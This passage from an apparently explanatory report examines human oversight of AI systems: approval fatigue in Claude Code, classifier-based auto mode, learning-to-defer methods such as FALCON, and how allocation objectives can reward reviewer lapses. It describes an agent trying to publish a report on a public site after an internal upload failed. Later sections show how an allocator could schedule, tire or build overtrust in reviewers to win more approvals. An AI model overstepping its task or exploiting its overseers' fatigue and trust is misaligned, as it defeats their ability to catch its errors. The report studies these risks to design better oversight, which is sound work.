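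Participants also seemed to catch more silent defects just after the agent's code had visibly failed. They caught 12 of 24 when the defect came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This is only a hint, because those 11 tasks came from six people and the catch rate for all silent defects before a visible failure was no different from the rate for all those after one. If it holds up, a reviewer's catch rate depends on the AI system's recent performance as well as on her own abilities. Robotics researchers build such changes into formal models of trust, which appear in "Experiments in which optimisers learned to use human weaknesses".

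Any of these signs will become less reliable if employers use it to manage people. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance and that a measure stops working well once it becomes a target. For example, a reviewer who learns that her employer counts minutes per file can leave a file open without reading it.

### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

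The largest test of whether people check an AI system's actions comes from Anthropic, which makes and sells the coding agent Claude Code. The agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and under manual approval it asks for permission before many of these actions. Over time people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity consider it a core vulnerability. It also cites work at Google DeepMind in which researchers anticipate attackers deliberately wearing people down with prompts. The problem is older than AI agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on such requests, cites research showing that people pay less attention to security warnings after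 repeated exposure.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) describes a coding study with 1,053 paid testers recruited through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. The vendor recorded each tester's decision, and Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, a setting in which an automated classifier decides whether an action may go ahead.

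The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6 per cent) and the classifier stopped 937 (89 per cent). The classifier stopped 800 that testers had approved, while testers stopped only six that the classifier had allowed, so both stopped 137 and both missed 110. Asking these testers to check whatever the classifier had allowed would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. The testers stopped 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier stopped, but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so the two tended to miss the same commands.

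The human catch rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The drop could reflect fatigue, but also complacency, because someone who has approved 50 harmless commands in a row has learned to expect harmless ones. A break in the middle of some sessions could help to separate the two, since it should relieve only the fatigue. Anthropic does not say that it randomly chose when to show the command that testers were meant to catch. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start.

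The sample is so large that chance can explain little of the gap between people and classifier. The result is less certain to hold for other people and other work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had no files to lose and perhaps wanted to finish and collect their pay. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The study cannot show which influence was stronger.

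People can do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of these seven. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, more than a third of the actions were out of bounds, and the study took about 11 minutes, whereas Anthropic's testers faced a single bad command in a session that could run past 50 prompts. Too much differs between the studies to say which difference matters most, but 13.6 per cent is clearly not a fixed human limit. It was also more debatable in Yan's study whether an action was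 wrong. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, and many of them may have wanted it to.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, which can work alone for longer if nobody has to approve each step, and it says that business customers using auto mode complete about 25 per cent more code changes. It also built the classifier it was testing. Willison (2026), an independent developer, responded in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't produce safe behaviour, but he notes that the classifier still missed 11 per cent, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post, reported that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped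 its instructions.

Anthropic's evidence from everyday use is much weaker than the evidence from its experiment. The company used an AI model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may do different work.

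Differences in flagging could also create a gap by themselves. Suppose each mode produced 60 seriously harmful sessions. If the safety system flagged 950 manual sessions, the rate would be 6.3 per cent. If it flagged 2,500 auto-mode sessions, perhaps because a blocked command is itself a reason to flag, the rate would be 2.4 per cent, even though auto mode had prevented no harm. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published percentages don't rule it out.

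### Prompts and plans

In normal use, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Careful users would do the same if 97 per cent of the commands were fine, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work.

Users who read every plan and prompt with perfect care would still reject 39 per cent of plans and 3 per cent of commands if those were the shares they disliked, so these figures don't show that people read plans but not prompts. A user may also reject a plan after changing their mind or because they want a different library, and neither involves catching an error.

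*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 61 per cent of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of action without close review. Personal carelessness therefore cannot fully explain why they failed to check. Developers who were more concerned about the risks were also no more careful when approving actions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers worked with an agent on plans before it began but did little monitoring while it was running.

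A plan might be easier to check than a command because it arrives once, in ordinary language, before the user has turned to something else. It also concerns what she wants, which she knows better than anyone, while a command concerns what a line of code will do to a computer. But a plan cannot show what the agent will do when something goes wrong. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but the classifier blocked it. Someone who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no warning of that attempt.

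An allocator can therefore choose the unit of review, along with the order and pace. The insurer could show its reviewer 30 claims from one garage together instead of scattering them over a week, and she might notice that every bill includes the same expensive part. But one careless click could then approve all 30 claims. To learn which layout works better, the insurer could plant the same errors in both and compare how many she catches per hour of work, since comparing rejection rates would not answer that question.

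### Automating approvals or supporting the reviewer

Anthropic responded by no longer asking people about most actions. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans run in auto mode unless the user has chosen otherwise, and in October it announced the same default for most of its other apps on those plans. Auto mode is therefore an allocator, because it determines which actions reach a person.

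According to the company's earlier description, auto mode works in three steps:

1. Actions that only read or search, and edits to files inside the project, go ahead without a check.
2. A fast filter examines everything else and blocks whatever looks doubtful. On its own it would stop 8.5 per cent of harmless actions.
3. A slower check examines only what the filter blocked, which cuts wrongly blocked actions to 0.4 per cent but lets more dangerous ones through.

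The checks use the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive explanation can't sway the result. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval.

Many users had already stopped checking. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off, and for those users a classifier that misses one dangerous action in ten is a large improvement. According to the earlier post, it may be less safe for someone who reads every command. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

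Mitchell and colleagues agree that approving every action wears people out, but they draw a different lesson. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer", which extends Bainbridge's argument about lost skills to AI agents. They therefore want developers to treat the reviewer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. Their proposals include:

- having the reviewer record her own view before she sees the system's
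- grouping related actions so that she can judge them together
- rotating people between tasks, and having them regularly do the work without AI
- dropping output targets that punish careful checking
- ensuring that nobody reviews work they would benefit from approving

They also recommend automated checks for anything that doesn't need judgement, so they don't object to using a classifier. The disagreement is about the role left to the human reviewer. Auto mode brings the reviewer in after the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent, when the situation is most likely to be confusing and she may not have looked at the work for hours. However, a run of blocks is a visible warning, and participants in Dissanayake's study did best straight after one.

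Yan's experiment offers some evidence that fewer prompts do not make people more careful. For a second group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that were out of bounds. These users blocked 53.9 per cent of the out-of-bounds actions, no better than the people who were asked about all 18 actions. But 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so fewer prompts might still help over a full working day.

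Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show they will adapt to agents, because a search engine only returns results to evaluate, while an agent asks people to authorise actions. Dissanayake's results support this argument, since people with more experience of AI agents were no better at catching silent defects. Practice with feedback may help. The share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28 to 51 per cent after they had seen how their first three solutions performed, although getting used to the tasks or realising what the study was about may also explain the rise.

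*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no experiment, so its proposals need testing before anyone relies on them. Yan's third group shows that a sensible idea can fail. The 35 people in this group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an out-of-bounds action, they approved it two-thirds of the time. Their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of people with no rules, yet they rated their control just as highly.

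## Building an allocation rule that accounts for fatigue

Once the insurer has a usable estimate of how a reviewer's accuracy changes over the day, it needs a rule that uses the estimate to decide who handles each claim. The simplest such rule would fit on a card, while the most elaborate takes millions of simulated decisions to train. More elaborate rules generally need more data about the people involved, so a builder should know how much the extra data would improve the allocation.

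### Fixed splits

A fixed split divides the work in advance. For example, the machine might settle every claim below a certain sum while a person handles the rest. Anyone can understand and challenge such a rule, but it can't adjust when a reviewer has slept badly or when all of a day's large claims are simple.

A company that has a person check everything as a precaution may get worse results than the person or the AI would achieve alone, whichever is better. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combinations beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The second comparison is slightly unfair to the combinations, because the better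 of two measured scores is usually better partly by luck.

The result depends heavily on whether people or the AI are better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the combination 69 per cent. On the birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

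Having a reviewer check every claim is therefore not a safe default. Her checks are most likely to help when she is better than the AI system at judging the claims, and fatigue may erase a morning advantage by 5 p.m.

Most of this evidence concerns advice rather than allocation. In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code newer experiments with generative AI, and again found that people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (by 0.35). Dividing the labour was associated with better results in the newer experiments, but the analysis cannot show that it caused them. Both reviews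 measure only performance, but a company may need a person in the process because the law requires one or because somebody must answer for the decision.

### Thresholds on estimated workload

A threshold rule shifts work or adds help when an estimate of the person's state crosses a set value. Heard and colleagues' system did this with readings such as heart rate and speech. Aricò, Borghini and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Automation Triggered by EEG-Based Mental Workload Index*, used brain activity. Twelve trainee air traffic controllers wore scalp electrodes while handling three minutes of easy traffic and three of hard traffic. The researchers trained software to tell the two recordings apart, then set a threshold for each trainee that detected as much of the hard traffic as possible with few false alarms.

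During the test, the system averaged the workload estimate over 30 seconds. When the average rose above the threshold, the radar screen hid alerts that were not critical and aircraft that would not enter the trainee's sector, and it highlighted whichever aircraft was calling. These aids came on more often in heavy traffic, and trainees worked faster when the aids were available. But the software distinguished easy from hard recordings only 75 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The study measured performance as speed per aircraft, so it does not show that trainees made fewer errors.

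A workload threshold can show that someone has too much to do, but not which cases she should give up. Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, developed a rule that settles both. For each case in a batch, the machine calculates:

referral index = expected cost if the machine decides − expected cost if the person decides while handling w cases

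The index falls as w grows, because a busier person makes more errors. For each possible w, the machine adds up the w largest indices, then chooses the w with the largest total saving.

Kaza and colleagues tested the referral rule on people who had two minutes at a time to classify objects on a simulated radar screen as hostile or not. They measured error rates at different loads in one group. A second group, of 14 people, worked with both the referral rule and a "blind" rule that always sent them seven objects chosen at random from 30. The penalty for errors was lower under the referral rule. In simulations, a version that chose which cases to send but always sent the same number did almost as well as the full rule. Most of the benefit came from choosing the right cases, so an insurer could keep a reviewer's load steady and lose little of that benefit.

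The study covers load rather than fatigue, since participants could rest between rounds. Its error rates also probably understate how often people err under pressure, because Kaza and colleagues discarded the data of the ten people, out of 28 in the first group, who had finished fewer than 55 per cent of their tasks. At the heaviest loads, much of the error counted as human arose because people ran out of time and the software then classified the remaining objects at random.

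### Learning to defer to a constant human

Kaza's rule takes the machine's classifier as given. A method called learning to defer can train the classifier and the allocation together, using examples of both correct answers and human answers. Here "defer" means that the machine hands the decision to the person, unlike the deference discussed earlier.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) introduced the method in *Predict Responsibly*. Older systems could decline a case for a fixed penalty, which treated whoever received it as equally accurate on every case. Their example is a model that is bad at recognising a rare, unpigmented form of melanoma. A system with a fixed penalty would pass such cases to a doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at recognising this form, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

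Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, set out what is now the standard loss, the quantity that training tries to make as small as possible:

L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

- x is the case, such as a claim file, and y is its correct answer.
- h(x) is the machine's answer and m is the person's.
- r(x) is the allocation: 0 if the machine decides and 1 if the person does.
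- 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false, so it counts an error.
- E is the average over all cases.

For each case, r(x) sets one of the two terms to zero, so the loss is the share of cases that end with a wrong answer. The loss is lowest when the machine gives its most probable answer unless the person is at least as likely to be right. If the machine has an 80 per cent chance of being right about a claim and the reviewer has an 85 per cent chance, the claim goes to the reviewer. A builder can also add a penalty for using the person's time. If that penalty is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the reviewer would need at least a 90 per cent chance of being right to receive that claim.

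Counting errors gives a neural network no hint about which small adjustment would help, so Mozannar and Sontag train on a smoother substitute that treats "defer" as one more possible answer:

training loss = −log p(correct answer) − 1{m = y} · log p(defer)

The part before the second minus sign pushes the machine towards the correct answer. The rest pushes it towards deferring, but only on cases the person got right. Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimising this substitute perfectly would produce the same allocation as minimising the original loss. Training both parts together also lets a small model concentrate on the cases people find hard.

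The loss assumes that m is the person's own answer, but a claims reviewer who sees the AI system's proposal may follow it. Mammogram readers similarly missed more cancers when a commercial product had failed to mark them. If the builder records the reviewer's answers without showing her the proposal, then shows it to her in deployment, the rule will overestimate her accuracy on cases where the AI system is wrong.

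The formula also gives the reviewer the same chance of being right about a given claim whether it is her first of the day or her 150th.

### FALCON and a human who tires

Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, make the person's accuracy depend on how much work she has done. Their method, FALCON, uses a simulated person who warms up and then tires. If n is the number of cases she has handled so far in a session, her accuracy is:

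- while warming up: start + (peak − start) · (n / n_peak)²
- afterwards: floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp[k · (n − n_mid)])

Her accuracy rises from its starting level to its peak by case n_peak, then falls towards its floor along an S-shaped curve. It is halfway down at n_mid, and k sets how steep the fall is. The counter n goes up by one whenever she handles a case, stays the same when the machine does, and returns to zero at the start of the next session.

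Each case the person handles now makes her less accurate later. A rule that only compares current accuracies would ignore this, and might send a fresh reviewer claims that the machine gets right nine times in ten, leaving her tired for the ones it gets right half the time. FALCON therefore treats the whole session as one problem, a constrained Markov decision process. At each step, the allocator uses the current case and the counter to choose the machine or the person. It receives a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise. The builder sets a lower and an upper bound on the share of cases that go to the person.

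Training repeats four steps:

1. The simulation draws a sequence of images and a random fatigue curve, so that the allocator meets many kinds of people.
2. The allocator assigns each image, and the simulation produces the answer.
3. A reinforcement-learning method called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes choices more likely if they led to more right answers than expected. It limits how far the allocator can change in one update.
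4. Two penalty weights, called Lagrange multipliers, enforce the bounds. One grows while the person's average share is too high, and the other grows while it is too low.

Zhang and colleagues, for example, set the bounds on the person's share of cases at 55 and 65 per cent so that the machine would decide about 40 per cent.

FALCON was compared with four earlier learning-to-defer methods on four sets of images. Each score below is a method's accuracy averaged over every possible split of the cases, from all going to the person to all going to the machine.

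| Dataset | Images | FALCON | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cifar100 | Everyday things in 100 classes | 74.0 | 71.0 |
| Chaoyang | Colon tissue in 4 classes | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Flickr10K | Photographs sorted into 8 emotions | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| MiceBone | Collagen fibres in 3 classes | 86.1 | 84.6 |

FALCON's advantage depends on how fast people tire. On Cifar100, with every method trained for the fatigue pattern it would face, FALCON led by 0.8 points when the person stayed accurate throughout, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue. It did nearly as well without being trained for the specific pattern, so a builder might not need a separate fatigue curve for each person. But when the person barely tired, no method gained anything by combining person and machine. An insurer whose reviewers tire as little as the mammogram readers in the CO-OPS trial would probably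 gain little from FALCON.

All the people in these experiments were simulated. For one test, Zhang and colleagues took a curve from a 1997 study in which radiologists' correct recall of patients fell from 78 to 66 per cent over 100 readings, and FALCON still outperformed the other methods. But the simulated people in that test were judging colon tissue, while the radiologists had been reading breast images.

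Human errors in the simulation are also random. A person who is 80 per cent accurate has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong on every image, easy or hard, and picks one of the wrong answers at random. This makes simulated people unusually useful for correcting the machine, because the images it gets wrong are no harder for them than any others. Real people often fail on the same cases as machines. Anthropic's paid testers, for example, missed most of the commands that its classifier missed.

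FALCON also doesn't model recovery within a session. Its fatigue counter never falls, so it cannot learn that a break would help or that two easy claims after a hard one might give the reviewer a rest. Every case also adds the same amount of fatigue, which is a poor fit for a method that tends to send people the hard cases. Ali and colleagues note that people may tire simply from getting the same type of task repeatedly.

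The comparison omits an obvious alternative, a rule that stops sending cases to the person after a fixed number. All four earlier methods assume that people never tire, so they unsurprisingly do worse in a simulation where people tire. Before using reinforcement learning, a builder should test how much of the gain a simple cut-off would provide.

### Adjusting to recent answers

FALCON's allocator receives a count of cases but no information about whether the person has been getting them right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses the person's recent results instead of assuming a particular fatigue curve. It adds time to the standard loss, so that r(x) becomes r(x, t) and m becomes m_t, and sums the errors over the session. A network with memory takes as input whether the person's last known answer was correct.

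Mou and colleagues' best evidence comes from three people who had labelled photographs online and whose accuracy changed as they worked. The researchers replayed 200 real answers from each person. Their method raised accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over a method that ignored time, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Unlike FALCON's tests, this one used real human errors. But the people had finished labelling long before, so the allocator's choices could not affect how tired they were.

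The feedback itself added little in simulations based on the same three people. Withholding it reduced performance by at most 0.36 points, because the network had already learned when each person's accuracy usually dropped. The feedback mattered more when someone departed from her usual pattern, as a reviewer might after sleeping badly.

A system that stops sending work to a tired person cannot detect when she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies allocators that learn in this way while people's availability and reliability change. Its general guarantee limits how far the allocator falls short of the best rule of the same type, on average per case, but this limit falls only tenfold when the number of cases grows a thousandfold. A small review team may never handle enough cases to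 make the limit small enough to be useful.

The method also requires a running record of each person's mistakes. Mou and colleagues warn that employers could use this record to monitor workers, and say it should be used only to allocate tasks.

### A session of 100 cases

Both methods try to maximise the number of right answers. A calculation with the first example curve in Zhang and colleagues' paper shows how this affects the person's workload. She starts at 90 per cent accuracy, peaks at 100 after five cases, and declines towards a floor of 70, with a steepness of 0.1 and a midpoint at 0.375 of the session. In a session of 100 cases, the midpoint falls at 37.5. Assume that the AI system is right 75 per cent of the time on every case. She becomes no better than the machine when:

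0.7 + 0.3 / (1 + exp[0.1 · (n − 37.5)]) = 0.75

The exponential must equal 5, so n = 37.5 + 10 · ln 5, or about 53.6. She is more accurate than the machine for about the first 54 cases, after which the machine should take over.

| Cases given to the person | Expected right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0 |
| 40 | 82.3 |
| 54 | 82.9 |
| 80 | 82.1 |
| 100 | 81.1 |

The total hardly changes across the middle of the table. Giving her 80 cases instead of 40 doubles her work and lowers the total by about a quarter of one right answer. The extra work might give her a headache or make her drive home dangerous, but this objective counts fatigue only through its effect on accuracy.

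Zhang and colleagues' AI model was right on 65 per cent of the Cifar100 images. If the machine in this example were only that accurate, the person would still be more accurate even at her floor of 70 per cent, and an allocator without an upper bound would give her all 100 cases.

A lower bound can require work from someone who is already tired. If the company requires a person to decide at least 80 per cent of cases, she must handle 26 after the machine has become more accurate than she is. The company may want that minimum to preserve human oversight, but she gets those 26 cases when she is least able to provide it. An upper bound does not fully protect her either, because FALCON's bounds apply to the average over many sessions. An average of 60 cases could mean 90 in one session and 30 in another.

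One way to account for fatigue is to use the penalty in Mozannar and Sontag's loss function for each case the worker handles. If that penalty equals a tenth of an error, the handover comes after 38 cases instead of 54, when her accuracy has fallen to about 85 per cent. Accuracy data cannot determine how large the penalty should be, because it represents harm to her rather than to the claims. Another way is to apply fixed rules before any learning begins, as the HAAS system does (see "Writing safeguards into the allocation objective").

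None of this exploits a lapse. FALCON would score higher if a person who never tired replaced the simulated one, so it passes the replacement test, and Zhang and colleagues report no exploitation. It passes because the simulation supplies the correct answer to every image, and each missed error therefore lowers the score. An insurer doesn't have correct answers for most of its claims, so it would have to reward its allocator for something it can observe, such as the number of claims closed.

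## How an allocation objective comes to reward human lapses

The invented example below shows how an allocator scored on approvals and rejections can come to favour a tired reviewer. Its numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic and do not describe any real insurer.

### One hundred decisions

An AI system decides 100 claims and gets 5 wrong. A rested reviewer rejects 4 of the 5 wrong decisions, and a tired one rejects 1. Neither rejects a correct decision. The allocator earns 1 point for each approval, because an approved claim is finished, and loses 3 for each rejection, because someone has to rework the claim while the customer waits.

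- rested: 96 approvals − 3 × 4 rejections = 84
- tired: 99 approvals − 3 × 1 rejection = 96

The allocator scores 12 points more when the reviewer is tired. The score rightly counts the value of finished claims and the cost of rework, but it leaves out the harm from errors that get through. This can happen even if everyone at the insurer knows that errors do harm.

Suppose each missed error does 20 points of harm. The rested reviewer misses 1 and the tired reviewer misses 4:

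- rested: 84 − 20 × 1 = 64
- tired: 96 − 20 × 4 = 16

The rested reviewer now wins easily. But the insurer can charge the allocator only for errors that it finds. Let q be the share of missed errors that someone traces and charges to the allocator's score. The scores become 84 − 20q for the rested reviewer and 96 − 80q for the tired one. The tired reviewer wins when:

96 − 80q > 84 − 20q, so 12 > 60q, so q < 1/5

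| Share of missed errors traced and charged | Score with rested reviewer | Score with tired reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84 | 96 |
| 10% | 82 | 88 |
| 20% | 80 | 80 |
| 50% | 74 | 56 |
| 100% | 64 | 16 |

The replacement test gives the same result. The rested reviewer is a suitable replacement for the tired one if the single error she misses is too hard for her even at her best, and therefore not a lapse. When the score ignores harm, replacing the tired reviewer with her lowers it from 96 to 84, so 12 points came from lapses. When the score counts all the harm, the same change raises it from 16 to 64. When it counts 10 per cent of the harm, the change lowers it from 88 to 82, so the allocator still gains from lapses.

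The threshold has a simple general form. Let a be the gain from an approval, b the loss from a rejection and h the harm from a missed error. Stopping one more error costs the allocator a + b, because it loses an approval and pays for a rejection, and saves it q·h. Lapses therefore raise the score whenever:

q < (a + b) / h

In the example this is (1 + 3) / 20, or one fifth. A builder can calculate it without knowing how many errors the AI system makes or how badly the reviewer tires. Those numbers affect only how much the allocator gains from her lapses.

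A partial correction may therefore leave the timetable unchanged. If the insurer improves its tracing of missed errors from 5 to 15 per cent, the tired reviewer's lead shrinks from 9 points to 3, but an allocator that picks the highest score will still choose the same timetable. Delay weakens the correction further by lowering q, the share of missed errors traced before the insurer calculates the score. If 30 per cent eventually come to light, but only half of those do so in time, q is 0.15.

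Real reviewers also reject some correct decisions, and the mammogram readers in the CO-OPS trial raised fewer false alarms as a batch went on. If the rested reviewer rejected two correct decisions and the tired one rejected none, the rested reviewer's score would drop by another 8 points and the threshold would rise to one third. Part of the tired reviewer's lead would then be a real benefit, since the insurer is better off without those two rejections, but a count of approvals doesn't distinguish that benefit from the missed errors.

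### Counting approvals as success

The insurer's objective goes wrong because it treats an approval as a success, and developers of AI agents can make the same mistake. Mitchell and colleagues point out that developers often evaluate agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users object. Tired users object less, so developers who train an agent on this feedback may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, without meaning to wear anyone out. This is an argument about what could happen, and Mitchell and colleagues do not report an actual case.

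Reviewers approve AI-written code more often as they gain experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people over seven months and 11,429 reviews of changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share of reviews requesting changes halved. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8 per cent in January to 29.1 per cent in June, so reviewers were not just becoming more lenient about all code.

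Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this pattern better than justified trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would produce the same pattern, since it leaves less to comment on. As they acknowledge, they had no direct measure of whether the agents' code had improved. An objective that counted approvals would have risen by about a fifth whether the reviewers had habituated or the code had improved.

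### Charging the error to someone else

An insurer can trace every error and still leave q at zero by recording the errors against the reviewer. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how this happens after accidents. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, although she had little control over it. Blaming her protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

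One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the autopilot, which needs their readings, handed control to the pilots, who failed to recover from a stall. American news coverage focused on the pilots' mistakes. Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish also criticises how regulators certify autopilots. Under the certification standard, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, the failure counts as the pilot's.

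A review queue can have the same flaw. If the insurer's database defines an AI error as a proposal that the reviewer rejected, any error she approves counts as hers. The allocator's score doesn't change, even if it sent her the proposal at the end of a nine-hour shift.

The operator does not always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the manufacturer took the blame. Elish notes that the technicians could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. Inquiries had also identified the fault by the time the accidents became public. A claims reviewer would have more trouble defending herself, because the log shows that she had the file open and clicked "approve".

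Elish studied a few famous accidents and how the public saw them, so her work does not show how often organisations shift blame in this way. It also concerns blame after a disaster, whereas an allocator's score depends on thousands of small, unpublicised errors. Her cases do show that finding the cause of a failure is a separate step from counting that failure against the system that contributed to it.

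The loss may also fall on a third party. Suppose the AI system wrongly refuses a valid claim for £500, the reviewer approves the refusal, and the claimant does not appeal. The insurer keeps the £500, so it gains from the missed error. Even an objective that counted all of the insurer's own gains and losses would therefore favour the tired reviewer. To correct the objective, the insurer would have to count the claimant's loss as well as its own.

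### Controlling the order, pace or trust

An objective that rewards lapses has little effect unless the allocator can help bring them about. If the allocator controls the order of claims, it can schedule doubtful ones for hours when the reviewer would be tired anyway. If it also controls the pace and the breaks, it can tire her by speeding up the work or delaying her breaks.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) makes a related distinction between variables that a system has an incentive to respond to and those it has an incentive to control. An allocator responds to fatigue when it moves hard claims to the morning, and controls fatigue when it cancels a break. This does not quite match the difference between accommodating a limit and exploiting a lapse, because an allocator that only responds to fatigue can still exploit it by saving doubtful claims for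 when the reviewer is tired. But an allocator that can control fatigue can cause lapses that would not otherwise have happened.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies systems that change their own inputs. One example is a news recommender that engineers score on how well it predicts clicks. It can score higher by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. Similarly, an allocator scored on approvals scores higher when its proposals are better or when its reviewer approves more readily.

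Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "present" if some behaviour would raise the score, "revealed" if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the system behaves that way. The example of 100 decisions shows only that an incentive is present.

In one of their tests, a program repeatedly predicts two random numbers, and the best guess for both is zero. If it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, it makes a larger error now, but the other number becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. Ordinary training minimized only the current error, and the program did not learn to do this. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. The measure of error stayed the same, but the programs often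 learned to make a larger error in one round to make the next round easier.

The operations manager described earlier, who kept each month's change if more claims closed, was acting as an outer loop. An allocator that optimizes only for the next claim is not rewarded for tiring anyone, but her choices select for effects that build up over the month, including fatigue. The test supports this comparison only in principle, because Krueger and colleagues deliberately built the trick into it.

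Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, prove a result about when changing a person is worth the cost. In their model, a person's "cognitive state" includes anything that affects how she evaluates what a system does. Their examples mostly concern preferences, but fatigue and trust fit the definition. The theorem covers a system that:

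- scores each moment by the person's evaluation at that moment
- can move her from one state to another
- cannot move her back

If the average score available in the new state is higher than the best available in the old one, then over a long enough period every optimal policy switches to the new state, however much this lowers the score at first.

The invented example shows why this matters more for trust than for fatigue. Suppose a reviewer who trusts the AI system too much stops 1 error in 5, just as the tired one does. Suppose also that the allocator loses 30 points while building her trust, because it has to send her many easy claims that the machine could have settled alone. If it then gains 12 extra points per 100 decisions, it recovers the loss after 250 decisions, which is on the second day at 150 claims a day. If the allocator lost 30 points by tiring her instead, it would not recover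 them, because it would gain only 18 points before she went home and slept. Trust can also disappear, for instance after the AI system fails visibly, but it usually lasts from one day to the next.

### Training on tired approvals

The insurer may also use the reviewer's decisions as a record of which answers were correct. In the example, the AI system is right 95 per cent of the time. If the insurer treats every approval as a correct answer, it will measure the system's accuracy as 96 per cent with the rested reviewer and 99 per cent with the tired one, who misses more of the system's errors.

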